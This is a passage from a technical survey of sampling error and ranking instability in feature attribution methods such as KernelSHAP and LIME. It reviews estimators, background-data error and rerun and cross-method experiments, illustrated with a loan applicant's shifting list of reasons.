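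They could not prove how fast the original converges, but they conjectured that its variance also falls in proportion to 1/n. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved this and derived the limiting normal distribution. In a test with four features and 1,000 repetitions, their formula already predicted the scatter accurately at n = 256. This suggests that the normal approximation behind the intervals is sound at ordinary sample sizes, although the test was an easy case because four features have only 14 coalitions to draw from.

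### Why paired sampling helps

Covert and Lee's other improvement is to evaluate each sampled coalition S together with its complement Sᶜ, which contains the features absent from S. They explained 100 predictions on each of four datasets and compared how many samples each estimator needed to reach the same accuracy. The figures are multiples of the number of samples the best estimator needed.

| Estimator | Census income | Bank marketing | German Credit | Breast cancer |
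|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |
| Unbiased, paired | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
| Original | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| Original, paired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pairing reduced the number of samples for the original KernelSHAP about ninefold on average. The reason becomes visible when the terms of the Shapley formula are in a different order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{(|S|-1)!\,(d-|S|)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S) - v(S^c)\bigr]$$

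The formula depends only on differences between the values of a coalition and its complement, so anything that v(S) and v(Sᶜ) have in common drops out. For savings, it gives ½(0.88 − 0.30) + ½(0.40 − 0.50) = 0.24. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, call half the difference the odd component of v and half the sum the even component. They prove that a regression on paired samples fits the two separately, so the even component cannot affect the scores. Without pairing, the even component's effect cancels only on average and adds noise to every run.

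Mayer and Wüthrich show that if features interact at most in pairs, a single order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values, so pairing removes the sampling error completely. In any order, the later of two interacting features gets the whole effect of their interaction, so averaging over the order and its reverse gives each feature half. Pairing can leave an error when three features interact. If the output changes only once all three are present, an order and its reverse give half the effect to the first feature, half to the last and none to the middle one, whereas the exact Shapley values give each a third.

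Mayer and Wüthrich also compare random orders with KernelSHAP, using pairing for both. Neither method is better in every case. In an example with ten features, KernelSHAP was more accurate for the same number of model runs. Random orders have an advantage when the features fall into groups that don't interact with each other, because each order gives every group its correct total. In a five-feature example, one order and its reverse gave exact scores for the two features that interacted only with each other, but gave another feature a score of 1.48 when its true value was 0.60.

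Pairing can also waste model runs. If v(S) and v(Sᶜ) always add up to the same constant, the second evaluation adds no information, and it would be better to evaluate an independent coalition instead. *Adalina* (2026) derives an exact condition for when pairing reduces the mean squared error of an estimator similar to unbiased KernelSHAP. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that pairing never makes KernelSHAP's limiting error larger, but they compare n pairs with n single coalitions, so the paired version uses twice as many model runs. Models that fail the condition seem to be uncommon in practice. The R package kernelshap no longer offers unpaired sampling.

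### Leverage scores and later estimators

KernelSHAP draws a coalition of size s with probability proportional to 1/(s(d − s)), which favours very small and very large coalitions. With 20 features, about 30% of its draws have just one feature present or just one absent. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, note that this choice is a heuristic, and that regression theory suggests drawing observations in proportion to their leverage, a measure of how strongly an observation affects its own fitted value. They prove that a coalition of size s has leverage 1/C(d, s), where C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. Sampling by leverage therefore makes every size equally likely, which reduces the 30% to 11%.

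For d features and a fixed probability of failure, on the order of d log d + d/ε evaluations are enough for Leverage SHAP to keep the squared error to at most εγ times the squared length of the true score vector. Here γ measures how badly the best additive model fits the value function v, so strong interactions make the scores harder to estimate.

They tested Leverage SHAP on eight datasets with tree models, for which they could compute the true values exactly. It had about half the squared error of the SHAP library's optimised KernelSHAP. On the Communities dataset, with ten evaluations per feature, the median error was about 10% of the length of the true score vector for Leverage SHAP, 13% for the library's version and 30% for plain KernelSHAP, which uses neither pairing nor sampling without replacement. Even the smaller errors could change the ranking of features. The two invented attributions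 in the first section are about 15% apart, yet all five of their ranks differ. In tests that removed one component at a time, pairing reduced the squared error by a factor of roughly four or more in every setting, a bigger improvement than leverage scores gave.

Newer estimators replace the linear regression with a more flexible model of v, called a surrogate, and compute the exact Shapley values of the surrogate. This can reduce the variance a lot, but it brings back the problem of bias. If the surrogate cannot represent v, its Shapley values may stay wrong however many coalitions the program draws. Fumagalli and colleagues avoid this with OddSHAP, which uses decision trees only to find the important interactions and then runs a regression on the odd component. With roughly 100 evaluations per feature on a crime dataset with 101 features, the mean squared errors were:

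| Estimator | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected surrogate | 5.3 |
| Random orders | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.75 |
| OddSHAP | 0.13 |

Sampling random orders would need about 20 times as many draws to match OddSHAP here, because its squared error falls in proportion to 1/n. *ShapleyOG* (2026) takes the same idea further. Its surrogate is a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions) that has no even component and is fitted to paired samples.

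### When to stop drawing

The error shrinks at a known rate, so a program can estimate it while running. For unbiased KernelSHAP, Covert and Lee estimate the variance directly from the draws. For the original version, they compute several independent estimates from m coalitions each, measure their covariance, and multiply it by m/n to get the covariance for n coalitions. Each score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval.

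Their stopping rule compares the largest standard error with the range of the scores. Sampling ends when

$$\max_i \text{SE}_i < t\,\bigl(\max_i \hat\phi_i - \min_i \hat\phi_i\bigr)$$

for a threshold such as t = 0.01. The same 1/n rate lets a program forecast early in a run how many draws it will need. In Covert and Lee's tests the forecasts were somewhat too high at first and improved as sampling went on.

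This rule limits error in the scores directly, but error in the ranking only indirectly. If the scores span 0.20, sampling stops at a standard error of 0.002. Two features whose true values differ by 0.02 are then ranked reliably, but two whose true values differ by 0.002 are still in the wrong order 24% of the time, by the same calculation as before.

Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP@k*, designed a rule for lenders, who must give rejected applicants the main reasons and so need only the k features with the highest scores. Their method compares two features, the selected one whose interval reaches lowest and the unselected one whose interval reaches highest. It stops when these two intervals overlap by no more than a tolerance ε. Features far from the boundary can keep wide intervals, and on common credit datasets this reduced the number of samples about fivefold on average.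 The tolerance means that a selected feature may score up to ε less than the true kth feature. Two runs can therefore return different lists that both meet the standard. (A later section covers methods that test the ranks themselves.)

### Error from the background sample

All of these results take the value function v as given. If v averages over 100 randomly drawn rows but the target quantity uses the whole training set, v has an error that sampling more coalitions cannot remove.

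With a linear model, this is the only sampling error. Coalition sampling adds none, because each feature changes the output by the same amount regardless of the order in which features are added. The score of feature i is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the background mean. That mean is estimated from B random rows, so the score's standard error is the absolute value of the coefficient times the feature's standard deviation, divided by √B.

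Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, extend this to any model. They show that a marginal Shapley value is the average, over background rows, of the Shapley values obtained by comparing the input with one row at a time. If these single-row values have standard deviation σ_b, the background contributes σ_b/√B to the standard error. For an unbiased estimate from n orders, with every coalition averaged over the same B rows, the two sources combine to roughly

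$$\text{standard error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{B}}$$

With σ = σ_b = 0.2 and the true values of 0.10 and 0.08 from before, again with independent errors, the results are:

| Orders n | Background rows B | Standard error | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.028 | 31% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.020 | 24% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.020 | 24% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.003 | under 0.01% |

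Sampling a hundred times as many feature orders barely reduces the error if the background stays at 100 rows, and an interval that accounts only for coalition error becomes misleading. In the second row of the table, such an interval extends 0.004 either side of the estimate and would contain the true value only about 15% of the time.

Merrick and Taly give an interval that covers both errors. The program draws a new background row with each new order, and the combined standard error is the standard deviation of the results divided by √n. They tested the background part on a model of hourly bicycle rentals. With 100 background rows, the hour of the day got a score of −10 rentals, with a 95% interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set as background, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. The average is small because large positive and negative effects cancel out. In over 60% of the comparisons with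 a single background row, the hour had the largest score of any feature. Such a feature has a large σ_b, so a precise estimate of its average takes many background rows.

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, checked the rate on a neural network that predicts deaths in intensive care. They used a version of SHAP that does not sample coalitions, and resampled the background data 100 times at each size. Going from 100 to 1,000 rows reduced the variance of the scores, summed over all 21 variables, by a factor of about 13, compared with the 10 predicted by theory. SHAP's computation grows in proportion to the number of rows, so this improvement takes ten times as much.

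When a dataset has few features, the background sample is often the only source of randomness. With eleven features or fewer, the SHAP library's default budget is enough to evaluate every coalition. Three of the four datasets that Hwang and colleagues studied have eight to ten features, so the study's budget of 1,024 coalitions covered every possible coalition for those three. The differences between KernelSHAP runs on those datasets, which the next section reports, therefore come from the background rows.

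### What a fixed seed does

A fixed seed makes a list repeatable but does not reduce the error from sampling coalitions or background rows. In the example with n = 100, about 24% of seeds give the wrong order, and an analyst who always uses seed 42 cannot tell by rerunning it whether it is one of them. A fixed seed is useful for audits because someone else can reproduce the list, but it also lets a lender try several seeds and keep the list it likes best.

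Fixing the seed may not make KernelSHAP's results repeatable. Hwang and colleagues found that its seed setting for coalitions had no effect when the program used only a subset of them.

Compressing the background can hide error in a similar way. For larger problems, SHAP's documentation suggests using a single reference value or summarizing the data with k-means, a clustering algorithm that produces a few representative points. In tests by Hwang and colleagues on a consumer credit dataset, attributions with a k-means background hardly changed between runs, but they were about three to eight times as far from the full-background attributions as those with a background of random rows. An analyst who chose the more stable method would therefore get attributions further from the full-background result. For the neural networks, part of the distance may have other causes.

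### LIME's coefficients

Covert and Lee note that LIME has the same kind of error, since it also fits a regression to a random sample. It estimates the coefficients it would return with infinitely many altered copies of the input. The model's outputs contain no noise, but because the model is not linear, they lie somewhat above or below the linear fit, and the estimated coefficients depend on which copies LIME draws. If the model were linear in which features are kept or deleted, the regression would be exact once the copies varied enough.

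A rough formula shows what matters. If LIME keeps or deletes each feature with probability ½, independently of the others, and s is the typical distance between the model's outputs and the fitted linear model, then

$$\text{standard error of a coefficient} \approx \frac{2s}{\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_j \pi_j)^2}{\sum_j \pi_j^2}$$

Here πⱼ is the weight of copy j and n_eff is the effective number of copies. With 5,000 equally weighted copies and s = 0.1, the standard error is 0.003. But LIME gives less weight to distant copies. If a narrow width leaves nearly all the weight on 50 copies, the standard error rises to 0.028, ten times as large. A narrow width also tends to reduce s, because the model is closer to linear near the input, so the net effect on the standard error depends on the model. Changing the width also changes the quantity that LIME estimates.

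The Lasso step makes small errors more visible. When two features are nearly tied for the last of the K places, a slight change in the sample can determine which one is selected, and the other's score drops to exactly zero. S-LIME, a later variant, addresses this problem by drawing more copies until the selection is stable.

### Methods without sampling error

The plain gradient and gradient times input use no random sampling and have no error beyond rounding. Software approximates the integral in integrated gradients with a sum over a finite number of points. The resulting error is the same on every run, so rerunning the method cannot reveal it. Completeness provides a partial check, since the program used too few points if the scores do not add up to f(x) − f(x′). This check does not work for KernelSHAP, because its regression forces the scores to add up to the correct total even when individual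 scores are inaccurate.

The structure of some models allows exact Shapley values to be computed without going through every coalition. TreeSHAP does this for decision trees, and Musco and Witter used it to compute the true values in their tests. Fumagalli and colleagues list other exact algorithms for linear models, Gaussian processes and graph neural networks. These methods have no sampling error when the analyst has chosen a fixed background as the definition of an absent feature, but they still have background error when the background is 100 random rows standing in for the training set. Alice's refusal came from a transformer, a type of neural network not among these models, and with 16 features her two lists could contain error from sampling both the coalitions and the background.

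## Experiments that rerun one method on one prediction

How often a ranked list changes depends on both the size of the sampling error and how close the scores are. Researchers measure how often it changes directly, by running one method several times on the same model and input. Much of the early work of this kind was on LIME.

### LIME and its selection step

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a random forest to classify breast tumours as benign or malignant from 30 measurements, then explained one of its predictions 100 times. Each run used 1,000 altered copies of the input and reported five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order changed between runs.

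For 20 runs on one tumour, they also computed the average Jaccard overlap (1 minus the Jaccard distance) between the top-k sets of every pair of runs. It was 0.61 for k = 1, 1 for k = 2 and k = 3, 0.66 for k = 4 and 0.59 for k = 5. So the same two features always took the first two places, though not always in the same order, and the same feature always came third. An overlap of 0.61 at k = 1 means that one of the first two features came first in 15 runs and the other in 5. Because the top three features are the same in every run, the overlap at k = 4 can't drop below 3/5, so an average of 0.66 means that the fourth feature matched in only about 15% of pairs.

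The Lasso step magnifies small sampling errors. It starts with all coefficients at zero and finds the feature that correlates most strongly with the residual, the part of the model's output that the linear fit has not explained. It raises that feature's coefficient until a second feature correlates equally strongly with the residual, then adds the second feature and continues until it has K features. Two candidates may be almost tied at any step, so a small error can decide which enters first, and that choice changes the residual for every later step.

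A toy example isolates this effect with the model y = x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃, which has no noise and three independent, normally distributed features. An ordinary regression on 1,000 points would recover all three coefficients exactly, but the Lasso selected x₃ before x₂ in about 20% of runs. In a sample of that size, independent features have chance correlations of about 0.03, which is enough to reverse the order of two features whose coefficients differ by 0.05. With K = 2, x₂ would get a score of zero in about one run in five, and x₃ in the rest.

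S-LIME adds a test to each step. Let ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ be the correlations of the two leading candidates with the residual, estimated from n copies, and let s² be the variance that a single copy contributes to their difference. The algorithm accepts the leading candidate only if

$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{n}}$$

The factor 2 is there because the question is whether a second run would choose the same feature, and that run would have sampling error of its own. For a 5% risk of a different choice, z_α is 1.645. If the test fails, the algorithm calculates how many standard errors apart the candidates are, which is z = (ĉ₁ − ĉ₂)/√(2s²/n), and starts again with

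$$n' = n\left(\frac{z_\alpha}{z}\right)^2$$

copies. This follows from the 1/n law for the variance. If 1,000 copies give z = 0.5, for example, the next attempt uses about 10,800. Two features with equal effects would keep the algorithm running forever, so the user sets an upper limit on n.

Another test case was a recurrent neural network that predicts sepsis in intensive care from 25 measurements over 24 hours, which makes 600 features. For two patients, plain LIME's average overlap was between 0.17 and 0.37, depending on k. Two sets of five features with an overlap of 0.18 share fewer than two features on average. Zhou and colleagues then repeated the tumour and sepsis experiments on 50 inputs each:

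| k | Tumours, LIME | Tumours, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

LIME used 1,000 copies throughout, fewer than two per feature in the sepsis case. S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the tumours and 100,000 for sepsis. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the extra copies, and the test's contribution is to decide when they are needed. The type of model matters too. When a support vector machine replaced the random forest on the tumour data, plain LIME's overlap for one input at k = 5 was 0.18.

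### Stability indices and document images

A year earlier, *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) had proposed two indices for users to check their own explanations. Both compare every pair of repeated runs and range from 0 to 100. The Variables Stability Index is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. The Coefficients Stability Index measures how often two runs' 95% confidence intervals for the same coefficient overlap.

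A test of the indices used a credit model trained on data from Italian lenders, with ten runs of LIME and seven features per explanation. For the same applicant, one choice of LIME's width and regression penalty gave consistent explanations, and another gave a different explanation on each run. The calculation took about ten seconds on a laptop.

A high value of the second index doesn't show that the coefficient is precise. Noisier runs have wider intervals, so if the intervals are correct, two runs that estimate the same coefficient have overlapping intervals more than 99% of the time, however noisy they are. Visani and colleagues warn that an explanation can be stable and still be far from what the model does.

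On images, how closely two LIME runs agree depends heavily on how LIME divides the picture into features. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, using a neural network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and forms. LIME blacks out random segments of the page and gives each segment a score. The average Spearman correlation between two runs was 0.43 when an algorithm called Quickshift made the segments by grouping similar pixels. It was 0.79 with another pixel-grouping algorithm, SLIC, 0.93 when the segments were the boxes of text on the page, and 0.975 with a plain 4 × 4 grid.

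The number of segments explains much of this. Adding a fine grid to the text boxes reduced the correlation to 0.62. Using more altered copies improved agreement for every type of segment, but more slowly when there were many segments. Spearman's correlation also gives every rank equal weight, so on a page with many small segments it may largely reflect changes in the order of segments that hardly matter.

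The most stable segments were not the most faithful. Telnoff and colleagues blacked out segments in order of their scores, expecting the model's confidence to drop quickly if LIME had found the ones that mattered. It dropped faster with the text boxes, and even with Quickshift, than with the 4 × 4 grid. Changing the segments also changes the features, and therefore the quantity LIME estimates, so a coarse grid gives precise estimates of the importance of coarser regions.

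### Repeated runs of SHAP

The most detailed rerun experiments on SHAP are those of Hwang and colleagues, from which Alice's example comes. They used four datasets and five types of model: a decision tree, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees, a simple neural network and the FT-Transformer, a transformer for tabular data. For each person in the test data, they ran KernelSHAP five times with a new background of 100 rows each time and compared all ten pairs of runs. The FT-Transformer with randomly drawn rows gave these results:

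| Dataset | Features | People | Pairs with different top-3 sets | Pairs with different leading features | People whose leading feature changed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 198 | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 79 | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| ACS Income | 8 | 9,192 | 24% | not reported | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 9,000 | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

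On German Credit and Diabetes, most of the changes are in second and third place. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting whether borrowers will fall seriously behind on their payments, two borrowers in three would also see a different top feature at least once in five runs.

Alice is not a typical applicant. All ten pairs of her runs had different top-3 sets, and no feature was in the top three in more than three of the five runs. The median applicant in German Credit has three features that are there in at least four runs. Her example shows how bad the problem can get, and the table gives a better idea of how common it is. Her scores were as follows:

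| Feature | Median score | Range of scores | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings status | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Checking account status | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 |
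| Existing credit lines | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 |

Existing credit lines, one of the three reasons on her first list, had a median score close to zero and reached the top three in only one run.

Selecting the background rows more carefully helped on only some datasets. Compress Then Explain (CTE) chooses 100 rows that together resemble the whole training set. On Give Me Some Credit, it reduced the share of pairs with different leading features from 42.9% to 32.0%, but on German Credit and Diabetes the share rose slightly. The leading feature also varied with conditional Shapley values. On Diabetes, it differed in 5 to 6% of pairs with a conditional estimator and 7 to 9% with the marginal one.

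### The reference models

Hwang and colleagues judge whether a difference between runs is large by comparing it with differences between randomly generated attributions. For ℓ2 distances, they divide a total score of 0.4 at random among the features, with about 70% going to the top third on average, and calculate the typical distance between two independent draws. For rankings, they use the Mallows model, which randomly perturbs one shared order. Each additional pair of features that departs from the shared order multiplies a ranking's probability by a factor q, between 0.3 and 0.5. They set the threshold for a large difference at the lowest average difference that either model produces over a range of settings.

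By this standard, ℓ2 distances exceeded the threshold in about 0% of comparisons with 100 background rows, while differences between top-3 feature sets exceeded it in up to 49% under random sampling. Hwang and colleagues conclude that distances between score vectors make attributions look more stable than they are.

The conclusion is right, since small changes in close scores can reorder a list, but the contrast between 0% and 49% exaggerates it. By the paper's formula, the lowest ℓ2 threshold for ten features is 0.125. The average division in the reference model would match three features scoring 0.093 each and seven scoring 0.017 each. If one of those top three exchanged scores with one of the other seven, the distance would be only 0.108, so replacing a leading feature would count as stable. The threshold for top-3 sets is below 0.5, the smallest distance between two different sets, so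 any change exceeds it. The 49% is therefore how often the set changed, which can be measured without a reference model.

The reference also depends on settings that Hwang and colleagues chose. They picked central values that roughly match the variation they observed, so the reference is less independent of the data it is used to assess. They describe it as a yardstick, not a significance test.

### Model seeds and explainer seeds

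Hwang and colleagues compared sampling variation with training variation by changing the seed for the background rows and the training seed separately, with five runs for each. On the two small datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, retraining usually changed the attributions more. On ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit, which have about 45,000 rows each, new background rows changed them more.

Hwang and colleagues suggest an explanation, which is that small training sets leave more room for models to differ. The choice of background rows may also contribute. The Diabetes training set has only 313 rows, so two random backgrounds of 100 rows share about 32, while two backgrounds from the 36,000 training rows of Give Me Some Credit usually share none. A later section covers other retraining studies.

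For German Credit, the experiment does not cleanly separate training variation from sampling error. The dataset has 16 features, and KernelSHAP used only 1,024 of the 65,536 coalitions. KernelSHAP's seed setting did not control which ones, so the runs with a fixed explainer seed still contained some sampling error. Part of the apparent training variation may therefore come from the choice of coalitions. The other three datasets avoid this problem because KernelSHAP could evaluate every coalition.

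### Confident predictions

Hwang and colleagues compared the stability of attributions for confident predictions, with a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1, and uncertain ones, with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The uncertain predictions generally had less stable attributions. But on Give Me Some Credit, the rankings for confident predictions were at least as unstable as those for uncertain ones for several types of model. Alice's refusal was also a confident prediction, with a probability of 0.94.

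A likely reason is completeness, the requirement that the scores add up to the prediction minus the model's average output. Only 6.7% of borrowers in Give Me Some Credit fall seriously behind, so the average output of a well-calibrated model is about 0.07. For a borrower with a predicted risk of 0.03, the scores must add up to −0.04. Unless large positive and negative scores cancel out, all ten features have small scores with tiny gaps between them, and a little sampling error can reorder them. Hwang and colleagues favour a similar explanation, although they did not measure the gaps within individual attributions.

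### Larger and compressed backgrounds

The variation falls as the number of background rows increases. For the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different top-3 sets fell from 49% at 100 rows to 19% at 1,600. Sixteen times as many rows should reduce the background error to a quarter, but the share of different sets fell less because features that are almost tied still swap ranks. On some datasets, the decline was not steady across the intermediate sizes.

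With the whole training set as background, the top-3 sets on Diabetes stopped changing, as they should when the program uses every row and every coalition. On German Credit, 9 to 13% of pairs still differed for the two neural networks. The background was no longer random, so these differences must come from the random choice of coalitions.

K-means backgrounds gave stable scores, but the previous section showed that these were further from the full-background scores, and they also put different features in the top three. On Give Me Some Credit, 78 to 90% of the top-3 sets from k-means backgrounds differed from those computed with the whole training set as background. The decision tree gives the clearest comparison, because some of the neural networks' outputs did not match between the two sets of runs. For the tree, 89% of the top-3 sets differed with k-means, 16% with CTE and 6% with randomly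 drawn rows.

### Studies with more stable results

Other recent experiments found far less variation in SHAP. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest to predict income from 12 features, then explained each of 120 predictions three times with KernelSHAP and five times with LIME. The median Spearman correlation between two runs was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME. For both methods, the median pair of runs had the same set of top three features.

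*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) ran each method 50 times on 50 inputs from each of four datasets. It estimated the distribution of each feature's score over the 50 runs and measured how far down the ranking the distributions remained clearly separate. SHAP's scores were practically identical in every run on two datasets but varied on the other two, where the ranking was usually least reliable near the bottom. SHAP's ranking was reliable at least as far down as LIME's for 74 to 100% of the inputs, depending on the dataset and model.

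These results are compatible with those of Hwang and colleagues because the reruns changed different things. In Patel's experiment, the score for age typically moved by 0.0003 between two runs of KernelSHAP. With only 40 background rows, a new draw of rows would probably have moved it much more, so the background seems to have stayed the same. Conti and colleagues' identical scores also imply a fixed background. Both studies therefore measure the error from sampling coalitions, which is small or absent when there are few features. Hwang and colleagues drew new background rows for every run, and on three of their four datasets these rows were the only source of randomness.

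The more stable results apply to a bank that uses its background rows to define what it means for a feature to be absent, while the results of Hwang and colleagues apply to a bank that uses the rows only as a stand-in for the training set.

Patel also switched off the SHAP library's default feature selection, which runs before the final regression and can give the unselected features a score of exactly zero. This selection resembles LIME's Lasso step and can have a similar effect. Hwang and colleagues ran KernelSHAP on a 278-feature dataset about irregular heartbeats, allowing ten nonzero scores per attribution. Two runs shared only about half of their ten features, and their top-3 sets differed in 78 to 84% of pairs.

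### How far more computation helps

One objection is that these calculations used too few samples. If the variation is only sampling error, users can remove it with more computation. S-LIME became more stable with more copies, and SHAP with more rows. Yuan and colleagues recommend a pilot run on about 100 rows to estimate the computation required, then the largest background that the user's computing resources allow. SHAP's documentation suggests using the whole training set for small problems.

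The computing time for a single disputed decision is often modest. Hwang and colleagues ran one configuration on Give Me Some Credit for 9,000 borrowers in about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or 9.6 seconds per borrower. The time grows in proportion to the number of background rows, so using all 36,000 training rows instead of 100 would take about 58 minutes per borrower. The result would be exact, because the calculation would cover every coalition and every row. At the same speed, an exact calculation for Alice, with 65,536 coalitions and 790 training rows, would take about 80 minutes. A bank that had to defend its reasons for refusing her a loan could reasonably spend that long.

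The same treatment for all 9,000 borrowers would take the processor nearly a year. With the 278 features of the heartbeat data, an exact calculation for an arbitrary model is impossible, however much computing time is available. A lender with many customers could run a quick estimate for everyone, then run the long calculation only for people whose leading features have similar attributions or who challenge the decision.

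The reply also depends on the user knowing which quantity to compute. Drawing more samples brings LIME's output closer to the coefficients for one kernel width and one division into segments, and SHAP's closer to the values for one background dataset. The k-means results show how much that choice can matter.

More computation also cannot widen a narrow gap between features' true scores. Conti and colleagues showed in simulations that, at a given level of noise, fewer of the top ranks are reliable when more features share the same range of true scores. An exact calculation would settle the order of the features but not make it more meaningful. If the medians in Alice's table are close to the true values, her savings status would rank above her checking account status by half a percentage point of predicted risk.

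## Experiments that compare several methods on one prediction

An exact calculation would give Alice a single SHAP list, but another method could still rank her features differently. Krishna and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on how often this happens. Their numbers changed between the 2022 preprint and the 2024 journal version, and this section uses the 2024 numbers.

They compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on four datasets:

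| Dataset | What the model predicts | Features | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | whether a commercial risk score rates a defendant as high risk | 7 | logistic regression, neural network, random forest, boosted trees |
| German Credit | whether a borrower is a high credit risk | 20 | the same four |
| AG News | the topic of a news text | about 44 words per text | a recurrent neural network |
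| ImageNet | the object in a photo | pixels or image regions | ResNet-18, a convolutional network |

Hwang and colleagues used a 16-feature version of German Credit. The two tree models have no usable gradients, so only LIME and KernelSHAP could explain them.

To limit sampling error in the comparison, Krishna and colleagues raised the number of samples until the attributions stopped changing noticeably. They settled on 2,000 samples for the tables, 500 for the news texts, and 100 altered copies per photo for LIME and KernelSHAP. This probably worked well on COMPAS, because its seven features allow only 128 coalitions. Whether it worked on the news texts is less certain, because 500 samples are only about 11 per word. Musco and Witter found large errors in plain KernelSHAP with similarly few samples, so noise may partly explain why KernelSHAP agreed so little with the other methods on text.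 Its average rank correlation with them was 0.11, compared with 0.27 for LIME.

For the neural network on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on multiple defendants. This is not very informative, because two random orderings of seven features have a negative correlation almost half of the time. Feature agreement was higher than most other measures, but this is not very informative either. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features, and two such sets must share at least three. Random sets share 71% on average, and Krishna and colleagues count a disagreement as non-trivial when agreement is below 75%.

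Chance plays a smaller role on the news texts, where random orderings would give a rank agreement of about 0.02 for the top 11 words. Most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1, so they put fewer than about one word in ten at the same rank. Less strict measures, such as weighted rank agreement, gave somewhat higher agreement on COMPAS.

### Which pairs agree

On the tabular data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. Methods from different pairs disagreed. Han and colleagues derived the same grouping from how each method perturbs the input.

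In logistic regression, attribution methods can rank features very differently even though each ranking is exactly right for what the method measures. The model's output is an increasing function of a weighted sum of the features. The gradient and SmoothGrad therefore rank features by their coefficients, while gradient times input, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, rank them by coefficient times value.

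Krishna and colleagues found similar or stronger disagreement on the neural networks. They suggest that complex models are harder to explain truthfully, so the methods are more likely to give different false explanations. This could account for the extra disagreement, but the disagreement on logistic regression can arise without any false explanations.

Krishna and colleagues added two datasets, the larger with 128 features, and found that overall disagreement changed little with more features. However, LIME and KernelSHAP correlated much less with the other methods on the larger dataset.

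### Regions and pixels

On photos, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. However, LIME and KernelSHAP scored image regions that followed the outlines of objects, while the gradient methods scored single pixels.

A photo has few such regions, and removing one can change the prediction a lot. At the network's usual resolution, the photo also has about 50,000 pixels, most of which have almost no effect alone. Neighbouring pixels contain similar information, so credit can shift between them without changing which part of the picture stands out. A rank correlation over all pixels therefore mostly measures the order of pixels that individually have little effect on the prediction.

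The choice of methods also contributes. LIME and KernelSHAP work similarly, since both switch features off, whereas integrated gradients and SmoothGrad disagree even on tabular data. But Krishna and colleagues found similarly strong disagreement between the other pairs of gradient methods on pixels, so the unit of analysis must explain much of the disagreement. A cleaner test would sum each method's pixel scores within the same regions and then rank the regions.

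### Transformer language models

Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 mostly use transformers, and their results also depend on the unit of analysis. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026) examines a classifier that detects dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture. The classifier uses BERT, an early transformer for text. Integrated gradients and Partition SHAP, a version of SHAP that adds and removes tokens (words or pieces of words) in groups, had a rank correlation of 0.36. Of the 20 tokens that integrated gradients scored highest, 11 had the same sign under Partition SHAP, about as many as expected by chance. Yet both methods highlighted the same kinds of evidence, namely vocabulary from the picture, discourse markers and transcription artefacts. A researcher could reasonably report that the model uses transcription artefacts, but not that a particular word counts towards dementia.

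Agreement can also depend on how easy the text is to classify. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) used DeBERTa-v3, a newer transformer, to sort medical abstracts into five diagnostic categories, with 1,000 abstracts per category. It compared the top 20 tokens from SHAP, LIME, occlusion, gradient times input and a method that combines gradients with attention. The methods agreed strongly in well-defined categories, where the model was also accurate, and much less in ambiguous ones, especially the catch-all category of general pathological conditions.

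A likely reason is that a clear abstract contains a few words that determine the prediction, and almost any method will find them. Agreement is then evidence about the abstract, but little evidence about which method to believe when they differ. Agreement is lowest for the uncertain predictions, which a clinician would most want to check.

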